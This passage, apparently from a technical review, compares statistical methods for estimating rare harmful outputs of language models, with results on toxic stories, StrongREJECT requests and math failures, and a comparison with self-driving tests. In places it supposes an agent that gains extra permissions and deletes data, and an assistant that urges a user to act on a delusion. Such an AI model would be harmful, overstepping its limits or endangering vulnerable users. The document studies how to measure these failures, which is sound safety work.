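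The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When GPT-2 had to write "the", "was" and "connect" within ten tokens, the method was 35 times more efficient if the words had to appear in that order and 11 times more efficient if they could appear in any order. For multi-word events with probabilities around 10⁻⁴ or higher, training took more compute than it saved. Gemma-2, the larger model, also needed more samples than GPT-2 to reach the same accuracy at ten tokens (about 1,400 versus 350, not counting training).

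To use the method on harmful answers, a tester would need a surrogate for harm. Yang and colleagues suggest using something that the failure requires. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the surrogate could reward the delete command. It would also reward some harmless runs, which wastes samples but does not exclude any failures. A surrogate that omits some routes to failure is more dangerous, because training may make those routes rarer and the distance penalty can't restore them.

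As with the sudden route in the random walk, the samples may not reveal the problem. The measured χ² can be zero even when the estimate misses half the failure probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't rule out missed routes. In most of their tests the surrogate closely matched the event, but people testing for real harms usually won't have such a close match.

### Weights multiply over a conversation

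These experiments all concern a single answer, and fifty tokens is shorter than most chatbot replies. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations but did not test it, citing limited computing power. A simulated user writes the user's messages and the altered model writes the replies. The weight of a conversation with n turns is then the product

W = w_1 × w_2 × … × w_n

where w_t is the probability of reply t under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal, given everything before it. The user's messages don't affect the weight because the same simulated user writes them in both cases.

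Each weight w_t averages 1 under the proposal. Its second moment, the average of w_t², measures how much it varies and is 1 only if the weight never varies. If the turns are independent, multiplying their second moments gives the second moment of W, the product of the weights. With a modest second moment of 1.2 per turn, W has a second moment of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, after 50 turns. Even without independence, it grows at least this fast if each turn's second moment is at least 1.2 whatever came before.

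*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance also grows exponentially with the length of a single answer, because small deviations at each token multiply. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove that for a broad class of decision processes, the variance grows at least exponentially while the weight of a typical run shrinks toward zero.

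A few conversations come to dominate the estimate. If the logarithm of each turn's weight has a normal distribution, the median conversation has a weight of about 0.01 after 50 turns, although the average is still 1. About one conversation in 800 accounts for half of the total weight. A test of 100 conversations would include none of these high-weight conversations 88% of the time, so its estimate would usually be too low.

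Even so, importance sampling isn't always worse than direct sampling, which also has a very large relative error for rare events. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, half of the conversations sampled from the proposal fail, and the weights of the failing conversations, divided by their average, have a second moment of 1.2 per turn. The formula from Yang and colleagues then gives the following sampling requirements.

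| Turns | Second moment | Conversations for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | about 1,100 |
| 20 | 38 | about 7,600 |
| 50 | 9,100 | about 1.8 million |
| 72 | 500,000 | about 100 million |
| 100 | 83 million | about 17 billion |

Direct sampling needs about 100 million conversations, regardless of their length. Under these assumptions, importance sampling still needs 55 times fewer conversations at 50 turns, loses its advantage at about 72 turns, and needs far more conversations at 100.

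The random walk shows that this growth is avoidable. In the swapped walk, the weight of a single step has a second moment of 1.76, which would multiply to about 7 × 10¹⁰ over the 44 steps of an average failing run. But the large and small weights within each failing run canceled out, so all the failing runs had the same weight and 75 runs were enough.

An ideal proposal achieves this cancellation in any system. If q_t is again the probability of eventual failure after turn t, the ideal weight for that turn is q_(t−1)/q_t. When the tester multiplies these fractions, every value but the first and last cancels, which leaves p for every failing conversation. The proposal must therefore adjust how hard it pushes to how close the conversation is to failure, whereas steering with a fixed strength pushes equally hard at every turn.

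Altering only the model's replies can also leave the user's steps toward a failure rare. In the earlier example of a gradual failure, q rose tenfold when the user mentioned a grand theory and a hundredfold when the user proposed to act on it. An unaltered simulated user would still take both steps in only about one in 1,000 conversations, however far the tester shifts the model. The tester could alter the user's messages too, but each altered message would add another factor to the weight.

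### Shortening the product

The simplest remedy is to stop multiplying once the failure has happened, since later replies can't undo it. If failures are equally likely at each of 50 turns, this reduces the average second moment from 9,100 to about 1,100. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill give examples in which shortening the product this way increases the variance, but these require rewards at more than one step of a run. A first failure happens only once, so shortening the product can't increase the variance here, though it doesn't help with failures at the last turn.

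They also study a method that replaces the product with the ratio of how often the two systems reach the current state. Under certain conditions, the variance then grows only with the square of the length. This would work for the random walk, where the level contains everything that matters about the past. In a conversation, any earlier message may matter, so the state is the whole transcript, and its ratio is the same product as before.

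Researchers who train language models often use approximations instead. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard practice of replacing the product of the token weights with their sum. That can work in training, where the aim is a stable update, but it doesn't give a probability. For the swapped random walk, it would put the failure probability at about 24. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups tokens into blocks and gives each block one weight based only on the tokens that follow it. This stabilizes training, but the block weights for a complete conversation still multiply to W.

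Altering only a few turns is more promising, because each unaltered turn has a weight of 1. With five altered turns, the second moment is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. But if the tester chooses the five turns in advance, failures at the other 45 remain as rare as before.

The tester can instead choose the model at random at every turn, with a 2% chance that the altered model writes the reply and a 98% chance that the original does. On average, the altered model then writes one reply in a fifty-turn conversation. The tester calculates each weight using the reply's probability under this mixture, so no reply can have a weight above 1/0.98, and no fifty-turn conversation can have one above 2.75. Angell and colleagues mix token by token, which limits the weight of each token, but the product of hundreds of those limits can still be enormous.

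This works very well for sudden failures. Suppose the original model has a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of failing at each of 50 turns, so p is 10⁻⁶, and the altered model fails half the time. About 39% of the conversations then fail. If the weights of the failing replies are about as uneven as before, a few hundred conversations are enough for a 10% relative error, whereas altering every turn takes 1.8 million.

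This method helps much less with gradual failures. Suppose a failure requires four unlikely replies at particular turns, each with a probability of about 3.2%, which again makes p about 10⁻⁶. Even if the altered model always gives the required reply, the mixture raises each probability to only about 5.1%, which makes failures just seven times as common. The estimate would remain unbiased if the tester used the altered model more often when a conversation seemed close to failure, but this would require a score for unfinished conversations, as multilevel splitting does.

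## Splitting half-written responses

Multilevel splitting needs a simulator that can continue from a saved point. A language model can easily do this because its next token depends only on the text so far. A tester can copy a half-written response and let the model finish each copy differently. Liu and colleagues do this with Weighted Ensemble sampling, a form of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate reactions between proteins. The original model writes every token with its ordinary probabilities, so the tester doesn't have to design a proposal distribution, and no importance weights multiply from token to token.

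### How Weighted Ensemble works

The method keeps a fixed number N of partial responses to one prompt. Each has a weight, which here means the share of the total probability it represents, not a ratio between two models' probabilities. The weights all start at 1/N and always add up to 1. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. The model extends every partial response by a set number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
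2. A rule sorts the responses into bins, ideally so that those in the same bin have a similar chance of eventual failure.
3. Each occupied bin gets about the same number of places in the next round. To fill a bin's n places, the algorithm draws n times, with replacement, from the responses in it. A response's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight, and some responses get several copies while others get none.
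4. If the bin's total weight is W, each copy gets a weight of W/n, so the bin's total weight stays the same.

Once the responses are complete, the judge examines them. The estimate is the total weight of those that fail.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial stories, each with a weight of 0.001, and that 990 are friendly so far and 10 are hostile. If a hostile story turns toxic 1% of the time and a friendly one never does, p is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. With one bin of 500 places for friendly stories and another for hostile ones, each friendly copy gets a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198, and each hostile copy gets 0.01/500 = 0.00002. About five of the hostile copies turn toxic, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.00002 = 10⁻⁴. The relative error is about 56%, compared with 316% for 1,000 ordinary stories, so the method is about 32 times as efficient. Nearly a third of the remaining variance comes from random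 variation in the initial number of hostile stories, which copying can't change.

### Why the score can't bias the estimate

Let w_i be the weight of partial response i and q_i its chance of eventual failure, and let S be the sum of w_i × q_i over all responses. At the start every response is empty, so every q_i equals p, and so does S. At the end, q_i is 1 for responses that failed and 0 for the rest, so S is the estimate. If neither extending nor copying changes S on average, the estimate is unbiased.

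Extending a response doesn't change S on average, because the response's chance of failure is the average of the chances after each possible continuation. Copying doesn't change S on average either. Each draw picks a response of weight w with probability w/W, so n draws produce n × w/W copies of it on average. Each copy has a weight of W/n, so the copies' total weight averages w, the same as before. In the example, each hostile story gets an average of 50 copies with a weight of 0.00002 each, which adds up to its original weight of 0.001.

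Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any score, any number of responses, and any sorting rule that uses only information available at that point, provided every occupied bin gets at least one place. The tester can change scores partway through.

The score does affect the variance. Copying at one checkpoint adds

Σ (W²/n) × V, summed over the bins

where V is the weighted variance of q among the responses in a bin. If they all have the same chance of failure, V is zero and copying adds no error. The score therefore doesn't have to estimate q accurately, as long as it groups responses with similar prospects. Random bins don't do this. In a large random bin with as many places as equally weighted responses, each response has about a 37% chance of getting no copy, even if it is about to fail.

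The rest of the variance comes from extending the responses. To minimize it, the bins whose responses have the most uncertain futures should have many places, so that each of those responses has a small weight. The ideal number of places is proportional to the bin's probability times the standard deviation of q at the next checkpoint, which in the example would give nearly every place to the hostile stories. But the tester doesn't know q, so Liu and colleagues divide the places equally among the bins. Adding bins can then increase the variance, because each bin gets fewer places.

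Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the variance that holds for any score, but it is far too loose for rare events. With 20 checkpoints, ten bins and 14,336 responses, it allows a standard deviation of about 0.08, thousands of times larger than a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. A sharper formula gives the variance for large samples, but it assumes the bins are fixed in advance. In the experiments, the bins depend on the responses sampled, so they treat the formula as an approximation.

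### Choosing a score for unfinished text

The ideal score would be q, but Yang and colleagues point out that calculating it means adding up the probabilities of every failing continuation. Even GPT-2 Small can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Before the first token, q equals p, so calculating the ideal score requires solving the original problem. Training a second model to predict q is also difficult, because ordinary responses contain too few failures to learn from.

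Running the harm classifier on the unfinished text instead measures only how harmful the text is so far. Early in a story there may be nothing toxic yet, so stories with very different chances of becoming harmful get nearly the same score.

Liu and colleagues therefore use the model's activations early on. They cite earlier research in which activations after only a few tokens predicted properties of the finished response, including its safety. Their algorithm clusters responses with similar activations and treats each cluster as a bin. At a preset checkpoint, it switches to the harm score. The clusters don't indicate which responses are dangerous. Because every cluster gets the same number of places, the early rounds favor unusual text of any kind, which helps only if the responses that end in failure are also unusual early on.

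Testers without access to the activations could use the harm score throughout or cluster the text with a separate embedding model. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance might be larger.

### The toxic-story test

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. In the prompt, a girl finds a huge old cabinet and tries to open it. A classifier scored the toxicity of each completed story. Of 1,048,576 stories sampled directly, 13 were toxic, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. With that many samples, direct sampling would produce no toxic stories about 84% of the time.

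| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4 activations, then harm score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
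| Angell and colleagues' steered proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |

The efficiency is p(1 − p) divided by the product of the number of samples and the variance between runs. Liu and colleagues report it only for Weighted Ensemble. The last two values come from applying the same formula to the reported spreads.

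Only the version that starts with activations did better than direct sampling, and its advantage was small. The standard deviation of its estimates was larger than their average, so a single run could easily be several times too high or too low. Reaching a 10% relative error would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8.1 million for direct sampling. Two other versions that used activations had efficiencies of 2.02 and 1.01. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and switching points, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

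The average estimates can't show which method is most accurate. The reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%. The average of the best method's 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, so its 4% difference from the reference is mostly luck.

Other common measures of quality are also misleading here. Using the harm score alone, 97% of the final stories were toxic, compared with 77% for the best version, but its estimates varied much more. The best version had an effective sample size of 752, which is meant to indicate that its results are as informative as 752 equally weighted failures. If those failures had been independent, the relative error would have been under 4%, but it was about 160%. Random bins had the highest effective sample size (4,085) and the worst estimates. The effective sample size depends only on the final weights, so it doesn't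 account for many copies sharing a beginning.

### Harmful answers from a larger model

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on requests from StrongREJECT, with a budget of 1,024 samples and five runs per method. The reference values come from 10,000 ordinary answers. The table gives average estimates for three requests, with effective sample sizes in parentheses.

| Method | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
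|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.59% | 3.79% | 0.25% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then harm score | 2.23% (5.9) | 3.19% (6.0) | 0.31% (1.6) |
| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 1.77% (4.7) | 2.06% (2.8) | 0.40% (1.3) |
| Angell and colleagues' steered proposal | 1.79% (5.9) | 2.13% (4.7) | 0.57% (1.0) |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.18% (3.9) | 0.79% (2.2) | 0% (0) |

Weighted Ensemble with activations came closest to the reference for all three requests. It also took less time than the other two methods, because it has no proposal to train. But these failures are not rare. A thousand ordinary answers would contain about 26 failures for the disinformation request and 38 for the harassment request. For those two requests, Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied by 0.52 and 0.76 percentage points between runs, while estimates from direct sampling with 1,024 answers would vary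 by about 0.50 and 0.60. Weighted Ensemble's spread was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, the rarest failure (0.07 points compared with 0.16), and five runs are too few to measure a spread precisely.

The harassment request also shows why agreement between runs is poor evidence of accuracy. The estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo varied by only about 0.4 points, but their average was 3 points too low.

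### Reusing samples when the definition changes

Developers often revise their definition of harm after a test. In the earlier example of a lowered toxicity threshold, samples from the steered proposal gave an estimate less than half the true probability. Liu and colleagues made the same change with Weighted Ensemble. Samples collected for a threshold of 5 gave an estimate of about 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ at a threshold of 3, compared with a reference value of 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴.

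If the definition of harm changes, the tester can judge the finished stories again, because Weighted Ensemble keeps some ordinary and mildly toxic stories, with weights that represent their full probability. The estimate is unbiased for any new definition, but it may be very imprecise if that definition covers a different kind of harm, because the bins will not have kept extra responses that lead to that harm.

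### Learning a forecast of failure

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also copies and drops partial responses, but it sets the number of copies using a learned forecast of q, called a twist function. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) developed the method for sampling text with a desired property, such as a positive review or a toxic continuation. After each extension, the algorithm divides a response's new forecast by its old one and makes copies in proportion to this ratio. A response whose forecast rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² gets 100 times as many copies as one whose forecast stays the same. The estimate is the product of the average ratios from all rounds.

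*Foresight* (2026), which uses the method outside language models, explains why wrong forecasts don't bias the estimate. The first forecast is set to 1, and the last is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failing response might have forecasts of 1, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 1, giving ratios of 10⁻⁴, 100 and 100, whose product is 1. The intermediate forecasts always cancel. They only need to be positive and fixed before the run. If the forecasts also influence which tokens the model writes, the algorithm must also correct for the changed probabilities.

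Bad forecasts can still cause under-coverage. If the forecast for one route to failure is a thousand times too low relative to the others, that route gets a thousandth of the copies it should. Weighted Ensemble protects against this to some extent because it gives even a bin with a tiny weight its share of copies, but this helps only if the neglected route has its own bin.

Training the forecast is a larger obstacle. Zhao and colleagues train it by contrasting examples of the target with other text. Yang and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison because, for a simple yes-or-no failure, this training requires examples of the failure, and finding them is itself a rare-event problem. In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng published an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events in language models. Using levels could reduce the shortage of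 examples, since milder versions of the failure are more common and provide more training data.

### Cutting and regrowing finished text

Transition path sampling, a method from chemistry, works with complete texts and, like subset simulation, can change their early parts. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues cut a finished text at some point and let the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new text by a rule that makes high-scoring texts more common by a known factor. If each extra point of score makes a text ten times as likely to be sampled, they always accept a higher-scoring replacement, and they accept one that scores a point lower with a probability of one in ten.

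They repeat this with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores, then combine all the samples using MBAR, a statistical method for weighting them. The basic method needs only the model's completions, not its activations or token probabilities.

Dorman and colleagues tested path sampling on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes for small children. One of their scores was a readability index that estimates the age needed to understand a text, so a high value is a kind of failure for this model. With about 400 million generated tokens per method, path sampling estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. For the rarest texts, doubling the number of steps still changed some estimates by nearly their whole value, and the researchers consider these estimates likely to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

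Many of the highest-scoring texts were not sophisticated prose. One contained a made-up name that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The readability index rises with the number of characters per word, so a very long nonsense word counts as very difficult. A rare-event method will find whatever raises the score, so the tester needs to read the samples to know whether the estimate measures the intended failure.

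Yang and colleagues later tested path sampling on their single-token events, whose probabilities they already knew. They gave it 1.38 times the computation of one of their own estimates, including training. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no failures for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to its small steps, since regrowing part of a text rarely leads from one isolated group of failures to another. Dorman and colleagues themselves warn that such events, which are absent from nearly all texts, need a score that rises smoothly as the text gets closer to the event.

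### Splitting at turns

Liu and colleagues tested Weighted Ensemble only on single responses, but the same algorithm could handle conversations. The N partial responses would become N partial conversations, and each extension would add a user message and a reply. The proof that the estimate is unbiased still applies if every copy continues with the same probabilities as the conversation it came from.

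The end of a turn is a natural checkpoint because the judge sees a complete reply instead of half a sentence. It can also look for warning signs that make sense only over several turns, such as the user's growing conviction. In the earlier example of gradual failure, q rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³, 10⁻¹ and finally 1, and conversations pass the four stages with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1. By the formula for splitting in stages, a 10% relative error requires about 21,600 partial conversations per stage, or 86,400 in total, compared with 100 million complete ones for direct sampling. Adding a level in the middle of each of the two stages with probability 0.01 would reduce the total to about 32,000. These figures assume that the judge recognizes every stage perfectly.

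If the whole rise happens within one reply, checkpoints between turns come too late. The tester could add checkpoints inside replies, but these would bring back the problem of scoring unfinished text.

The tester must also draw later user messages from the user model separately for each copy. Splitting has an advantage over altering only the AI model's replies because the algorithm can also copy conversations in which a simulated user happens to take an unlikely step toward failure, and the tester doesn't have to change the user model. But the user model's messages must vary enough for the copies to diverge. A recorded conversation with a real person can't supply these continuations, because nobody knows what that person would have said to a different reply.

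Many simulations give each user a fixed personality or goal at the start, and copies of a conversation must keep it. Suppose nearly all failures involve a type of personality that one in 10,000 simulated users has. A run that starts with 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of including no such users, and copying cannot add one. The tester would have to oversample unusual personalities at the start and give those conversations smaller weights.

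Long conversations also need many rounds of copying, each of which can lose useful variety. If 1,000 equally weighted conversations stay in one bin for 99 rounds, drawing each copy independently leaves descendants of only about 20 original openings. *Foresight* uses systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly so that equally weighted conversations each get exactly one copy. Copying only when the scores have spread apart would also help.

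Splitting can also require a lot of storage. To continue a conversation quickly, a model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token, about 128 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision. A hundred-turn conversation with 400 tokens per turn takes about 5 gigabytes, so 1,000 separate conversations take about 5 terabytes. Copies can share the results for the part they have in common. The tester can instead save only the text and have the model reread it at each turn, but over a hundred turns the model then processes about 50 times as many tokens as the conversation contains. A judge that rereads the transcript after every turn adds the same extra work, while in direct sampling the judge reads it only once, at the end. A twofold saving in samples, like the one in the toxic-story test, could easily be too small to make up for this extra computation.

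## Learning where failures lie with the cross-entropy method

Steering and splitting both search the replies a model might give. A tester can also search the inputs for the kinds of request that make failure likely. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for arithmetic, where a wrong answer is easy to recognize. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

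### Word problems with blanks

Kim and colleagues wrote nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that current models answer almost perfectly. In one, a farmer has a field of 10 to 50 hectares with 2 to 61 fruits per hectare, and the model must work out the yearly harvest. The farmer's name, the fruit, the unit of area and the time between harvests also vary. Each template has roughly 100,000 possible problems, all equally likely.

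The model answers each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as final. A failure is a wrong final answer or a tie. To save computation, the researchers stored 16 to 40 answers per problem and sampled the repeated answers from these. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### Learning which values fail

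The proposal fills each blank independently, with a separate probability for each possible value. At first, all values of a blank are equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the tester draws a batch of problems, keeps the ones the model gets wrong, and calculates each value's weighted share of these failures. This is the same cross-entropy update as in the random walk, where it learned the share of steps that were rises. The probability of each value then moves a tenth of the way toward that value's share. If a round has no failures, the proposal stays the same.

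For the final estimate, the tester mixes the learned proposal with the original distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from the original, no problem can have a weight above 10.

For example, on the harvest template with 16 votes per problem, Gemini's failures were as concentrated as they could be on one field size and one number of fruits per hectare. These were apparently 35 and 43, since Kim and colleagues give 35 × 43 as the product that Gemini gets wrong. The template has 9 field sizes and 60 fruit counts, so one problem in 540 contains this product. The overall failure rate was 9.53 × 10⁻⁴, which means Gemini got about half of those problems wrong.

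If every round contains failures, ten rounds raise the probability of 35 from 11% to 69% and the probability of 43 from 1.7% to 66%. After mixing, about 41% of the sampled problems contain both numbers, which is 220 times the original share. Each failure therefore has a weight of about 1/220 in the estimate.

The 99% confidence interval is

estimate ± 2.58 × s/√n

where n is the number of problems and s is the standard deviation of their results, counting a failure as its weight and a correct answer as 0. For the harvest problems, this gives 9.53 × 10⁻⁴ ± 0.14 × 10⁻⁴.

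This formula assumes the estimate is normally distributed, which can be badly wrong if a few rare failures have large weights. Kim and colleagues checked the formula by running each test 100 times and comparing the intervals with a reference value from a billion resampled votes. They calculated savings only for settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference value. A tester who doesn't already know the failure rate can't select settings this way, so the published savings are somewhat optimistic.

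### Failure rates and savings

The saving is the number of problems that direct sampling needs divided by the number that the new method needs, including those used for learning, to get an equally narrow interval. The table shows some of the results when a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution.

| Model and template | Votes per problem | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
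| Gemini, harvest | 8 | 0.127% | 2.75 times |
| Gemini, harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 2.59% | none |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 4 | 0.150% | 3.7 times |
| Qwen, length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16.4 times |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. No other combination of model and template gave more than about a 17-fold saving, and many gave less than a 5-fold saving.

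None of the nonzero failure rates measured is close to 10⁻⁵, the rate that corresponds to five nines. The lowest, for gpt-oss on the fish template with 24 votes, was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. For combinations that produced no failures, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. That is the Clopper-Pearson limit for a million independent trials, but the votes came from stored answers to only about 100,000 problems. Qwen had 16 stored answers per problem, which allow only one independent 16-way vote on each, so its data support an upper limit no lower than about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.

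### Why the failures were easy to find

The method saves computation because the failures are systematic. For Qwen, 86% of the failures on a template about sweetened drinks occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. The model took the 1 as one cup of water and converted it into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. For gpt-oss, 82% of the failures on the juggling template involved the fraction 2/7. In one failure, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. People's names, drinks and places made little difference. Kim and colleagues had no reason to expect such patterns, but they found them in most of the combinations they examined.

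Voting makes the pattern clearer because it removes occasional slips, which rarely affect most of the answers to a problem, but often leaves errors that the model makes about half the time. On the harvest template, going from 4 to 16 votes removed 89% of Gemini's failures, and nearly all the remaining failures involved the same two numbers.

However, a chatbot user usually sees only one answer, and a harmful one is a failure even if the next fifteen would have been safe. Voting would remove the sudden, random failures that a safety test needs to count. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective without voting, or when errors are spread widely. The 156-fold saving therefore can't be assumed for harmful conversations.

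### The earlier test on simulated traffic

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) had already applied the cross-entropy method to long interactions between cars. It estimated how often a self-driving car would get into a dangerous situation on a simulated highway. The car shared a 2-kilometer stretch of road in California with five other vehicles, whose drivers had the same role as the user model in a conversation.

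To model these drivers, the researchers used public recordings of real traffic. They trained one neural network to drive while training a second to distinguish its actions from those of real drivers. They repeated the training to get a group of slightly different drivers, and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the final layer of the driving network. Each draw from this distribution gave a new driving style.

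The cross-entropy method then shifted these 404 numbers, along with the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, toward values that led to danger. The researchers limited how far each number could move, to keep the driving realistic and the weights stable. Because the simulator drew all these values before the drive began, the weight didn't grow with the length of the drive.

O'Kelly and colleagues also scored near-failures, using the lowest time to collision during each drive. Time to collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In each round, the method learned from the most dangerous 1% of drives. The learned proposal favored drives in which other vehicles boxed in the self-driving car and those behind it were about 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, because the simulator measured distance from the car's center, which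 is closer to its sides than to its ends.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. For the rarest event in one test, 100,000 drives from the proposal gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 45%, compared with 71% for 100,000 ordinary drives. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 drives. The formula for direct sampling gives a relative error of about 37% for 600,000 ordinary drives, so the method saved no drives on this estimate. In the main experiment, on a car that steered by camera images, learning the proposal took only 20,000 drives. Another 50,000 drives from the proposal gave a relative error of 31%, compared with 41% for the same number of ordinary drives.

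The first proposal also worked less well for events milder than the one it was trained on. At one milder threshold, its estimate was 19% (about 2.5 standard errors) below the value from 1.3 million ordinary drives.

More recent tests change the other drivers' behavior during the drive. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues altered only the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, and only at dangerous moments, so every other step has a weight of 1. In *Part II* (2026), they tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

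### Checking simulations against real driving

Self-driving cars now cover enough distance to test such estimates. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rates for crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

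A simulated estimate for the same cars and streets could be compared with these figures, but even this much driving is a weak check on the rate of the worst crashes. About 180 injury crashes give a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The published figures imply only about three serious crashes, which give an interval of 0.002 to 0.032, so a simulated rate of serious crashes could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and still agree with the record.

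Real crash data can also show that a model of other drivers is wrong. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two models of the random variation in driving. The model based on a normal distribution consistently underestimated crash risk, while the model that allowed more extreme behavior gave realistic crash rates. Importance sampling can't correct an error in the driver model, so Liu, Wang and colleagues adjust how often simulated drivers overlook a nearby vehicle until the mix of simulated crashes matches real statistics.

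### Describing users by parameters

A conversational version would replace the blanks in a math problem with a description of the user. The tester draws a description, gives it to the language model that plays the user, and lets the conversation run. Suppose the failure is that the assistant urges a user to act on a delusion, and that four parameters matter:

| Parameter | Risky value | Share of real conversations |
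|---|---|---|
| Topic | The user's own scientific theory | 2% |
| Mood at the start | Elated | 5% |
| Persistence | Repeats the claim whenever the assistant doubts it | 10% |
| Length | Willing to continue beyond 50 turns | 10% |

If the parameters are independent, one conversation in 100,000 has all four risky values. Suppose that 10% of these conversations fail and no others do, so p is 10⁻⁶. A proposal that picks each risky value 80% of the time gives all four in 41% of conversations, so about 4% of its conversations fail. Estimating p with a 10% relative error takes about 2,300 conversations from this proposal, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

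Every failure has the same weight:

(0.02/0.8) × (0.05/0.8) × (0.10/0.8) × (0.10/0.8) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵

The tester changes only the description and keeps both language models the same, so the weight doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. This avoids the growth in variance that makes it hard to alter every reply. The tester also doesn't need access to the activations or token probabilities of the model under test.

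The shares in the table have to be joint shares from real use. Kim and colleagues could treat their blanks as independent because they had written the problems that way, but persistent users probably also have longer conversations. If the persistent users in the example were exactly the ones willing to continue beyond 50 turns, ten times as many conversations would have all four risky values, and p would be 10⁻⁵. A tester who multiplied the separate shares would report a tenth of the true risk.

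The length of a conversation depends partly on the assistant. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations went on much longer after some kinds of exchange. The parameter should therefore be the user's willingness to continue, and the simulation should determine when the conversation ends. The user's mood can also change during the conversation, so the description should set only the starting mood.

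### Finding the first failures

The example started with a good proposal, but the method would have to learn it. If the first round samples 10,000 ordinary conversations, the chance of seeing even one failure is 1%, so Kim and colleagues' algorithm would almost certainly leave the proposal unchanged, round after round.

A better starting distribution helps. Suppose there are 50 topics and five values for each of the other parameters, and the tester makes all 6,250 combinations equally likely. One conversation in 62,500 would then fail, which is 16 times the earlier rate, and 100,000 conversations would contain 1.6 failures on average. That is still very few, and the update might also fit accidental features of those one or two conversations.

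Near-failures provide many more examples to learn from. A judge could score how strongly the assistant endorses the user's theory, and the method could learn from the top 1% of conversations, as O'Kelly and colleagues did with time to collision. A round of 10,000 conversations would then provide 100 examples. This works only if mild endorsements tend to involve the same kinds of user as dangerous ones. If most mild endorsements came from short, cheerful chats, the first update would move the proposal away from the real failures by making long conversations rarer.

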